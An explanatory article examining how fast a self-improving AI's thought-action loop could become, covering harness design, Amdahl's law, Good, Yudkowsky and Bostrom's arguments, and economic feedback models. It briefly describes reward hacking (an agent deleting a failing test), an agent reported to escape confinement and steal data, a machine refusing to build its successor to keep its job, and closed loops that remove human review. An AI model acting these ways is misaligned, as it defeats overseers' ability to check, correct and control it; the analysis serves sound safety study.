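# Could a self-improving AI close the loop between thought and action faster than expected?

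## What the loop between thought and action is, and what sets its speed

A self-improving AI system is one that helps produce a better version of itself. Most current examples start from a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which also enables it to answer questions and write code. Engineers turn the model into an agent by placing it inside a second program, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies instructions, runs commands for the model, keeps notes between steps and decides when to stop.

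An agent works in a loop: it observes its surroundings, plans, acts, measures the result and revises the plan. The cycle time is how long one full turn takes, including waiting. For example, an agent whose job is to speed up the training of a small language model reads the training code, chooses a change, writes it, starts a trial run, waits for the chips to finish, compares the new running time with the old one and starts again. If the agent can also change itself, for instance by rewriting its own scaffold, later turns may take less time than earlier ones. It is an open question how much time this would save, and whether delays outside the system, such as the hours a trial run needs or the days a manager needs to sign off a change, would cancel the gain.

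### The inner loop and the outer loop

A self-improving AI system has two loops. The inner loop does a task, and the outer loop improves the system that does the task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes both. In the inner loop, the harness assembles the text that the model will see, the model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and returns the output. When the model signals that it has finished, the harness runs tests and sends any failures back for repair. The outer loop diagnoses failures that recur across many recorded runs, proposes a change to the harness code, validates the change on tasks reserved for that purpose, and deploys it if it passes.

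An improvement to the harness carries over into every later turn, while an improvement to one piece of work helps only that piece. Suppose an agent spends two hours of each turn working out the layout of the same set of files, and a fix that removes this work takes 20 hours to find and test. The agent recovers those 20 hours after ten turns, and after a hundred turns the fix has saved 200 hours. If only five turns remain, the fix would save just 10 hours, so the agent would do better to skip it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) separates the running cost of each task from the cumulative cost of building and revising the harness.

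The gain can also compound, because the outer loop consists of work that agents do, such as reading logs, writing code and running tests. If the improved agent does that work, a faster inner loop also speeds up the next round of improvement. Whether this happens depends on the design. In Lehmann and Vahdati's set-up, the model revises its task harness through a separate coding tool that never changes, so improving the harness doesn't improve the reviser. Shah and Kathrotia describe the choice as a trade-off. Restricting edits to the task harness keeps the search for improvements predictable, while letting a system edit its own improvement procedure can yield better search tools but uses more compute.

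*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a change of state to count as this kind of self-improvement. Feedback from the system's own runs must drive an update procedure that stays available for further updates, and accepted changes must persist into later runs. An agent that only adds to its logs does not meet these conditions, but one that extracts a reusable procedure from those logs does.

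The usual name for the compounding case is recursive self-improvement, but writers use the term for different things. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the AI developer Anthropic, uses it only for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the loosest definitions would cover almost any technology that has ever contributed to its own improvement. A definition between these suits the question of speed best. In this sense, AI improves an AI system and each gain helps to produce the next, but people may still do part of the work.

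### What a system can change about itself

A model's compute context is everything the model runs in and on. It has six layers, listed here roughly from the cheapest and quickest to change to the most expensive and slowest.

| Layer | What it is | What a change could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model can take into account at one time | A better next step, within seconds |
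| Stored memory | Notes, records and procedures that outlast a task | Less time spent solving the same problem twice |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools and control code | Fewer wasted steps, and several steps at once |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training sets | Greater skill, and so fewer failed attempts, across many tasks |
| Serving software | The program that runs the model on its chips | The same thinking in less time on the same chips |
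| Share of hardware | The chips the system may use | More experiments, or more copies of the agent, at once |

The upper layers also differ in how long a change lasts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as its weights plus its scaffold, which includes stored memory. The paper treats the state of the current task as separate, and the agent usually discards that state when the task ends. Rearranging the context window therefore helps only with the current task unless the agent also writes something to memory.

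Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to undo than weight updates, which are more expensive and more stable. Wei and colleagues add practical reasons for starting with the scaffold. An edit reuses the model that is already running, works even on a rented model whose weights the user cannot change, and lets people compare the old and new versions line by line. New weights require a training run and then deployment. A system can work on both layers, each at its own pace. Chen (2026), in *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization*, describes two outer loops around one kind of inner loop. One outer loop updates the weights, and the other revises the harness after each batch of tasks. Both use data from the inner loop.

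The order is less firm at the bottom of the table. An engineer might patch serving software in an afternoon, while a large training run can take months. The need for permission is usually what slows changes to the last two layers. Many users share the same serving software and chips, so a faulty change harms them as well as the system that made it, and whoever controls the chips has other uses for them.

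A system also has to work out whether a failure comes from a flaw in the harness or a limit of the model, and Shah and Kathrotia give a rule for this. If the model's reasoning identifies the right repair but the run still fails because an editing tool rejected the format or an earlier instruction dropped out of the context window, the harness needs fixing. If every tool works, the model has all the information it needs and repeated attempts still fail, editing the harness is unlikely to help.

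Computing power needs to be further divided by use. Training compute is used to set a model's weights, inference compute to run the finished model, and experimental compute to do trial runs. Cunningham and colleagues treat the three as separate inputs to AI progress. These uses compete when the stock of chips is fixed, so a company that runs more copies of an agent to produce more ideas has fewer chips left to test them.

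Changes to the first five layers mostly shorten the time a system spends thinking, and a larger share of hardware mostly shortens the time it spends on experiments. None of the six does much to shorten the time it spends waiting for someone else.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard rule for such cases in 1967, in an argument about machines with many processors. If an improvement affects a share p of the original time and makes that part s times as fast, the speed-up S of the whole is

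S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

As s grows without limit, S approaches 1 / (1 − p), so the parts that did not get faster cap the overall speed-up.

Suppose a 100-hour research cycle consists of 70 hours of thinking (planning, writing code, interpreting results), 20 hours of experiments and 10 hours of waiting for approval. A system that thinks 50 times faster cuts the thinking to 1.4 hours, but the experiments and the wait for approval still take 30. The whole cycle therefore takes 31.4 hours, which is about 3.2 times faster.

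| Case | Thinking | Experiments | Approval | Full cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 h | 20 h | 10 h | 100 h | 1 |
| Thinking 50 times faster | 1.4 h | 20 h | 10 h | 31.4 h | 3.2 |
| Infinitely fast thinking | 0 h | 20 h | 10 h | 30 h | 3.3 |
| Thinking 50 times faster, experiments four at a time | 1.4 h | 5 h | 10 h | 16.4 h | 6.1 |

Making thinking infinitely fast, rather than fifty times faster, would save only another 1.4 hours. Running the experiments four at a time saves 15 hours, if they do not depend on one another's results and there are enough chips to run them. Approval, which took up a tenth of the original cycle, then takes up 61%. Halving the approval time would then cut the cycle to 11.4 hours, 8.8 times faster than at the start, and no further gain in thinking speed could save as much time. The same arithmetic applies to organisations, and Anthropic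 gives human code review as an example from its own work.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the amount of work in each turn is fixed. A real research process can break both assumptions. A system could begin planning its next turn while it waits for approval, at the risk of having to discard that work if approval is refused. The amount of work can also change. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems. Likewise, a system that thinks 50 times faster could still spend 70 hours thinking each turn, and do what would have taken 3,500 hours at the old speed. The cycle would be no shorter, but the experiments might be much better chosen, and the system might need far fewer of them. How far thought can replace experiment is one of the main disagreements between people who expect a large speed-up and people who expect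 a small one.

Ten copies of the agent complete ten times as many turns in a week, but each turn still takes 100 hours. The extra copies help a lot when there are many separate ideas to try, but very little when each turn needs the previous turn's result.

The pace of improvement also depends on how much each cycle yields, since it equals the gain per cycle divided by the time per cycle. If cycles become 3.2 times shorter but each yields half as much as before, improvement speeds up only 1.6-fold. An elasticity, the measure economists use for such relations, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more experimental compute brings 0.4% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to define self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such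 as staff or chips. They distinguish this from an intelligence explosion, an idea dating back to the 1960s, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. A large one-off speed-up of the loop could happen without either.

### Measuring and approving

Once the other steps are fast, approval takes up much of the loop's time, so the obvious way to shorten it is to take people out of the approval step. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three degrees of loop closure in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic check judges the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. In the 100-hour example, moving to a human on the loop would remove the ten-hour wait from all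 but the few turns that end in a release.

Measurement replaces the reviewer in a closed loop. The loop depends entirely on self-instrumentation, which is a system's measurement of its own speed, errors and resource use in order to change itself. The danger is reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent can delete a failing test instead of repairing the program. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent cannot edit them. This protects the files but does not fix a test that measures the task poorly. An undetected false gain is harmful in a fast loop because many later turns will build on it before anyone notices.

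### What would count as faster than expected

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off early. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that each group held assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic could blame their limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools that would soon improve.

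A claim that the loop has closed "faster than expected" is testable only if it specifies an expectation, a date and a measure. The expectation has to be someone's, such as a forecaster's estimate, the median answer to a survey, or a trend line that somebody drew in advance. The date establishes what people knew when they formed the expectation and when it should be compared with the results. Suppose a forecaster predicts in January that some measure of AI ability will double every six months. That implies a fourfold rise by the following January, so an eightfold rise would be faster than expected and a threefold rise slower. A forecast that gives a range is better still, because results should exceed a good forecaster's middle estimate about half the time, so a result slightly above it is no surprise.

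The choice of measure needs the most care. Cycle time inside AI companies would be the most direct one, but Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence on automated AI research as patchy and almost wholly dependent on what companies volunteer, so outsiders mostly use substitutes. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour time horizon may itself need twenty minutes or two days to do a ten-hour task. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly without the loop getting faster, and figures for one cannot settle a forecast about the other.

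## Arguments from first principles about very fast minds

Decades before anyone could measure how quickly an AI system moves between thought and action, mathematicians and philosophers tried to work out from general principles how fast that loop might become. Their conclusions depend mainly on how much further improvement they assume each extra unit of effort brings.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

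The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

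The early steps follow from the definition, but the explosion also requires that design work get harder more slowly than the designers improve. Suppose the first new design takes 12 months and each generation of machines works twice as fast as the one before. If every design takes the same amount of work, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them fits within two years. If each design takes twice as much work as the last, every generation takes 12 months and the pace stays constant. If each takes three times as much, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the designers keep improving.

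Good came closest to stating such a premise when he replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for that figure. His argument also covers only a single step, from human level to well beyond it, and doesn't establish whether the hundredth improvement would cost as little as the first.

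Good also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, because the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Salib (2026) takes the possibility of refusal more seriously in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, and argues that it should lower estimates of existential risk from AI.

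### Redesigning the designer

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, shifted the argument from how capable an AI is to what it improves. People have improved their tools, knowledge and research methods for thousands of years, but the brain that does this work has stayed much the same. An AI could also change the part of itself that does the work. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's definition, under which recursion begins when people give an AI the task of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms.

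Sustained recursion requires improvements that make a program better at finding further improvements. Applying a program to itself is not enough to do this. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a chip, and an engineer can run an optimising compiler on its own code to get a faster compiler. Running it again gains nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares this one-time gain to buying a single bond. A $100,000 bond at 5% pays $5,000 a year if the owner spends the interest. Sustained recursion is more like reinvesting the interest, which then earns interest of its own. An owner who reinvests 80% of it sees the holding grow by 4% a year, to about $324,000 after 30 years.

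Yudkowsky then made the stronger claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or grow explosively, and is very unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. This assumes that returns will not happen to fall at exactly the rate that keeps progress steady. In the example of the machine designers, progress was steady only if the work per design doubled exactly as fast as the designers' speed.

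But steady progress is less of a coincidence than this suggests. Chip makers improved their chips at a fairly regular rate for decades by spending more on each generation as the work got harder. An AI company can also add staff and chips when progress slows, or spend less when progress comes easily.

Other critics expect the gains to run out. One contributor to *Why AI may not foom*, an online discussion, points out that a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. That is true of one program doing one fixed task, but a new method can gain far more than tuning an old one. Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. It cut the steps needed for N samples from roughly N² to roughly N log N, or about 50,000 times fewer for a million samples.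 However, some tasks have a proven minimum number of steps. For example, any method that sorts N items by comparing them needs at least roughly N log N steps on one processor.

Nobody knows how far AI research is from the fastest it could go. Yudkowsky's later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats the returns from using intelligence to improve intelligence as an open problem.

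### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) separates thinking faster from thinking better. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice at any speed. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a digital mind could use components ten million times faster than neurons, with signals that travel about two million times faster. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would have more than 900 years of working time in an eight-hour day.

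Fast components do not guarantee fast thought. Good expected computers to have a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse rate, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would need a vast number of parts working in parallel, as the brain does. A machine that does in sequence what the brain does in parallel loses much of this speed advantage. Imagining a mind a million times faster than ours helps show what speed would change, but the figure is not an estimate of how fast any AI system thinks.

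To describe how quickly a system might improve, Bostrom divides optimization power by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or the effort that each further unit of intelligence costs. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* writes the ratio as an equation. Without its constant, this is

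dI/dt = O / R(I)

where I is the system's intelligence, O is optimization power and R(I) is the recalcitrance at that level of intelligence.

Bostrom's crossover is the point after which the system itself, rather than people, supplies most of the optimization power, meaning the effort that goes into improving the system. Suppose a company's staff supply 100 units of effort a month and the system supplies 10. Doubling the system's contribution raises the total from 110 to 120, or 9%. Later, when the system supplies 1,000 units and the staff still supply 100, another doubling raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100, or 91%. By then, a gain in the system's contribution raises the total effort by almost the same proportion. Whether improvement speeds up still depends on recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance also doubles during this later doubling, the rate of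 improvement falls slightly. Economists have since built this condition into formal models.

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low at the critical moment because a system that had just reached human level might gain quickly from extra hardware or from reading the whole internet. Large language models have weakened both reasons. They learn from a large part of the public internet before they can do useful research, and their developers already run them on very large numbers of chips. A system that reaches the crossover this way will have used up some of the easy gains.

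### Room for faster thought, and for faster signals

Sandberg reviews how much faster each part of a computer-driven process could become before reaching a physical limit. Computation could speed up the most. Molecular devices start to break apart above about 10¹⁵ switches per second, because the energy involved is enough to break their chemical bonds. Sandberg estimates that computers in 2018 were about 100,000 times slower than that. The theoretical limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer is far higher, at about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but the matter inside would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. These limits show only that thought is not already near its top speed, and nobody has a design that approaches them.

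Engineers can still send more data per second, but they cannot make signals arrive much sooner. Radio waves already travel at nearly the speed of light, and light in an optical fibre travels at about 70% of that speed. London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a message through a straight fibre and its reply would take about 0.053 seconds. For a mind that runs k times faster than a person, a delay of d seconds feels like k × d seconds.

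| Speed of the mind | How long the reply seems to take |
|---|---|
| Human speed | 0.053 seconds |
| 1,000 times faster | 53 seconds |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 14.8 hours |

A very fast mind must be small to think as a single unit, because light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Copies on two continents would work more like colleagues who exchange letters. Bostrom suggests that a speed superintelligence might cope with its slow surroundings by being tiny or by living in a virtual world.

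The faster a sensor takes readings, the less information each one contains. If a million particles of light reach a detector every second and it takes a thousand readings a second, each reading collects about a thousand particles. At a million readings a second, each collects about one, and random variation is about as large as the signal. As Sandberg observes, a decision has to wait until enough information has arrived, however fast the computer is.

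### Does the world have to keep up?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the main objection to arguments from speed in a 2008 essay, "Thinkism", his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody could work out how human cells age just by reading everything written on the subject, however quickly, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which must wait for cells to grow and divide.

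In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommended slow-motion videos to convey the risk from AI, since people might look that slow to a machine that thinks much faster. Some readers raised a similar point in reply, that the machine would still have to act through motors, laboratories and people. The videos illustrate how long a fast mind could think between two events, but the mind may not be able to make more events happen in that time. Sending a command to a one-metre robot arm and getting a signal back takes about ten cycles of a one-gigahertz chip. If the arm then needs half a second to move, another 500 million cycles pass.

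This is Amdahl's law applied to the physical world, and it would settle the matter if the number of physical steps were fixed. People who expect a large speed-up reply that a fast thinker can often reduce that number.

Simulation removes some of the steps. Where scientists know the governing equations and have enough computing power to solve them, they can calculate a result instead of waiting for it, as weather forecasters do. Kelly's example is harder, because a simulated cell cannot reveal a mechanism of ageing that nobody has discovered and put into the model.

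A fast thinker can also choose better experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 components is faulty, and a technician can test any group of them at once to see whether it contains the fault. Testing components one at a time could take 999 tests, but testing half of the remaining candidates each time takes at most ten. More thought cannot guarantee an answer in fewer than ten, because no test is certain to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates.

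The technician could even choose ten overlapping groups in advance so that the pattern of results identifies the component, then run all ten tests at once. The search would take no longer than a single test. Not every problem can be split up like this. Sandberg contrasts adding up a million numbers, which enough processors can do in about 20 rounds, with tracing the paths of three bodies that attract one another, where each step depends on the one before.

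Finally, some goals need very little physical action. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories and uses them to build its own fast machinery, with a turnaround of about a week. This scenario requires the molecules to work almost on the first attempt. AlphaFold, an AI program, can now predict the shapes of most proteins, but biologists still have to test new designs in the laboratory, which gives Kelly's objection some support.

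A better answer to Kelly is that some goals are purely digital. An agent can write software, look for security flaws or trade shares without having to move physical objects. Improving AI software is also a digital goal, and the main physical delay there is the time it takes to run trials on chips. Kelly's objection therefore applies more to a fast mind's work in medicine or manufacturing than to its work on its own code.

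### Which "self" improves?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is, a question most of these arguments skip. Salvaggio argues that where people draw the boundary of a system affects what they think it can do. The answers range from a single agent with its own code and notes to a whole company with its staff, data centres and suppliers.

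Today's self-improvement loop still relies partly on human specialists. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the blogger invertedpassion, describes firms that hire specialists in fields such as corporate buyouts to design simulated tasks, complete with documents and criteria for success. AI companies buy these tasks by the thousand and train their models on them. Agents can speed up parts of this process, but the specialists' knowledge still comes from outside the model.

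How long each cycle of self-improvement takes depends on what counts as the self. If the self is one agent, a cycle might take minutes, but the agent can improve only what it can reach alone. If the self is the company, it can also change its training data and buy more chips, but each cycle then includes the time people take to agree and suppliers take to deliver. *Superintelligence 5* points out that organisations tend to be slower than their members. A shop assistant can try to stop a thief at once, while the retailer may spend months or years working out the procedures that put the assistant there.

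How "self" is defined also affects whether recursive self-improvement is new. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson thought many people would improve many technologies over decades or centuries, each making others possible. Yudkowsky's argument needs a narrower definition, in which the self's own way of thinking changes.

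One reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* correctly objected that an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not it regards the result as itself. But the boundary of the "self" matters for control, because a loop inside one agent lacks the company staff who could notice a problem and refuse to continue. Jackson raises the same issue in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

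Salvaggio also doubts that a closed loop would work well. Many agents are copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, which Salvaggio compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The essay cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished human papers. The agents could engineer the experiments but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. The microphone comparison fits best where a model grades its own work. Timing a program in a trial run adds information from outside the model, although somebody still has to decide that running time is the right thing to measure.

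### From speed to danger

To stop a harmful process, people have to notice it, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. They have to finish before the process does irreversible damage, and a faster loop between thought and action leaves them less time. Suppose a company needs three days to get from the first warning sign to a shutdown. In that time, a system whose loop takes a day completes three cycles, and one whose loop takes ten minutes completes 432.

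Much of the delay in responding to an event can be the time it takes to notice it. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that an AI agent at OpenAI escaped its confinement, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. Nobody discovered the incident for several days.

Sandberg explains the danger through control theory. A helmsman who reacts too slowly oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. A regulator that can no longer keep up with what it regulates may suddenly start making things worse. In a small example from financial markets, oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message about the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier and trading programs reacted as if it were news. Checking the message first would have taken too long to be worthwhile.

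Bostrom classifies takeoffs from human-level AI to superintelligence by comparing their length with the time people need to make decisions. As Sandberg describes them, a slow takeoff leaves society time to deliberate, a medium one mainly leaves time to use plans prepared in advance, and a fast one leaves no time for human decisions to matter.

A very fast system could cause a catastrophe only if it also did something harmful, could act outside its sandbox, and faced defenders who had not become faster themselves. Some defences already work at machine speed, such as the circuit-breakers that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move too far. But Sandberg warns that these stop only the events their designers described in advance, and can create a false sense of security. The physical delays that Kelly describes also help the defenders. A plan that requires a new factory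 gives people months to notice it, though one that needs only network access may not.

Competition makes it harder to slow down on purpose. Sandberg cites a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work delays them, so each team has a reason to cut that work. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse the related choice of whether to start recursive self-improvement while another party faces the same decision.

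AI could be dangerous even if the loop closes slowly. Salib stresses that AI could hack systems, deceive people or control weapons without improving itself, and that people could misuse it to make biological weapons. Anthropic makes the narrower claim that the methods people use to secure, monitor and shape AI systems matter much more under full recursive self-improvement, when those systems build their own successors.

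### What reasoning alone can settle

Arguments from first principles can show that something is possible. Nothing in known physics prevents a machine from thinking far faster than a person, and no rule of logic prevents it from working on its own design. These arguments can also show the direction of an effect, such as that faster thinking shortens the loop between thought and action if nothing else changes.

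I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute the argument for an intelligence explosion, because no step in the argument depends on a date.

The size of the speed-up is just as hard to derive. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could make quantitative predictions about a takeoff, since real progress would include sudden jumps and bottlenecks that recursion would amplify. A reader asked whether that was a reason to say "I don't know what will happen" rather than rule out a moderate pace. The reader had a point, because uncertainty about the returns means a moderate pace is also possible. Lambert, for instance, accepts that AI self-improvement is real but argues that it will not lead to a fast takeoff. In November 2026, Conitzer wrote that the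 field still lacked clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

Choosing between these positions requires estimates of the returns. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from existing data and found that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but was apparently getting stronger.

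## Economic models of self-improvement

That calculation uses a model in which AI progress is a loop with three links. Research effort makes AI algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Cunningham and eight other economists express the strength of each link as an elasticity and multiply the three together. If the product is greater than one, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

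### The three links

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. In 2026 they needed about 700 times less compute than in 2019 to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. More research raises efficiency, but usually with diminishing returns. The economist Charles Jones built the standard model of this process in 1995. Later studies of industries from farming to semiconductors found that steady progress required ever more research, because new ideas became harder to find.

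The return to research is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort can support. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace. With a return of 2, effort has to grow by only 41% each time, and with a return of 0.5 it has to quadruple.

The next link is from algorithmic efficiency to capability. Economists usually assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute. This lets them estimate the link by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute.

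The last link runs from capability back to research effort, which here combines the work of people, the work of AI agents and experimental compute. It is the hardest link to measure, because it depends on how much a better model helps with real research and not on how well it does in tests. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × response of capability to efficiency × response of research effort to capability > 1

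If the product is below 1, each round of improvement adds less research effort than the next round requires, and progress slows unless something outside the loop grows. If outside inputs keep growing and the elasticities stay constant, the model's equations imply that feedback with a product of p multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1 / (1 − p). A product of 0.5 would double the pace, but progress would still depend on growth in outside inputs.

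### Working the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year, as had the staff of leading AI companies and the stock of AI chips.

For capability, the economists use the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. Across past models, each doubling of compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points on the index, so the elasticity of capability with respect to compute is about 6.5. A different scale would change this elasticity, but the response of research effort to capability would change in the opposite direction, leaving the product of the two the same.

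With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

No one has measured that effect directly, so the economists estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold uplift in a company survey. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That gives a product of about 0.6, so the loop would have to be around 1.7 times as strong to sustain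 itself.

Efficiency that triples every year doubles every 7.6 months. The table shows what these figures would mean for the pace of progress if staff and chips then stopped growing, the elasticities stayed constant and doubling research effort doubled the rate of discovery.

| Research effort gained per index point | Product | Time for the next three doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no help from AI) | 0 | 11, 22 and 44 months |
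| 9% | 0.6 | 9, 12 and 16 months |
| 15% | 1.0 | 8, 8 and 8 months |
| 20% | 1.3 | 7, 6 and 5 months |

At 9% progress slows down, but the third doubling still arrives after about three years instead of more than six.

The economists think that the true figure is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of those early models could do much research. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company was getting much more value from them. An average over 16 points would hide such a change. If the first eight points had added 2% each and the last eight 17% each, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the loop would already have passed the threshold.

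The result also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They also cite two estimates that cover all stages, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. A tenfold gain would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. An error in the uplift could have the opposite effect, because the economists consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

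### Why an acceleration might not last

Elasticities can change as a system improves, so a loop that meets the condition today may fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and describe two ways it could end.

If AI improves only some parts of training, the other parts can come to use most of the compute. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute in place of time, and progress stalls until AI can also improve the other process.

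A component can also approach a limit on how much it can improve. Kernels, for example, are low-level programs that carry out single operations on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If they already run at 50% of the chip's full capacity, perfect kernels would be only twice as fast, however many agents work on them. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may still improve much more.

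The economists expect AI to help most where results are quick to check. An agent can confirm within minutes that a kernel runs faster, while testing a new model architecture may take a long training run. Early gains may therefore come mostly from the components that are easiest to test, which aren't necessarily those with the most room to improve.

An acceleration could also stay narrow. The loop requires only that models get better at improving algorithms, which they might do without getting much better at medicine, management or other work that is hard to score. Algorithmic efficiency would then rise quickly with little effect on most of the economy. But a narrow system might discover something more widely useful, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

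### When AI does all of the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the point when AI systems can do all AI research without people. They argue that companies could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would immediately speed up progress. They then ask whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion because it would need no new hardware.

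The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is simpler when AI does all of the research. The research workforce then equals the number of chips multiplied by the number of AI researchers each chip can run. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, so acceleration sustains itself if the return to research is above 1. Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that the return is probably above 1. In that case, they argue, the first fully automated systems could produce dramatically better ones within months.

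This is consistent with the finding that today's loop is too weak, because the 9% figure describes how much current models add to research that people still lead, while Eth and Davidson describe research without people. But Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1, which is right at Eth and Davidson's threshold. Other estimates do not settle whether the return exceeds 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges extend below 1. Eth and Davidson's own range is 1 to 4.

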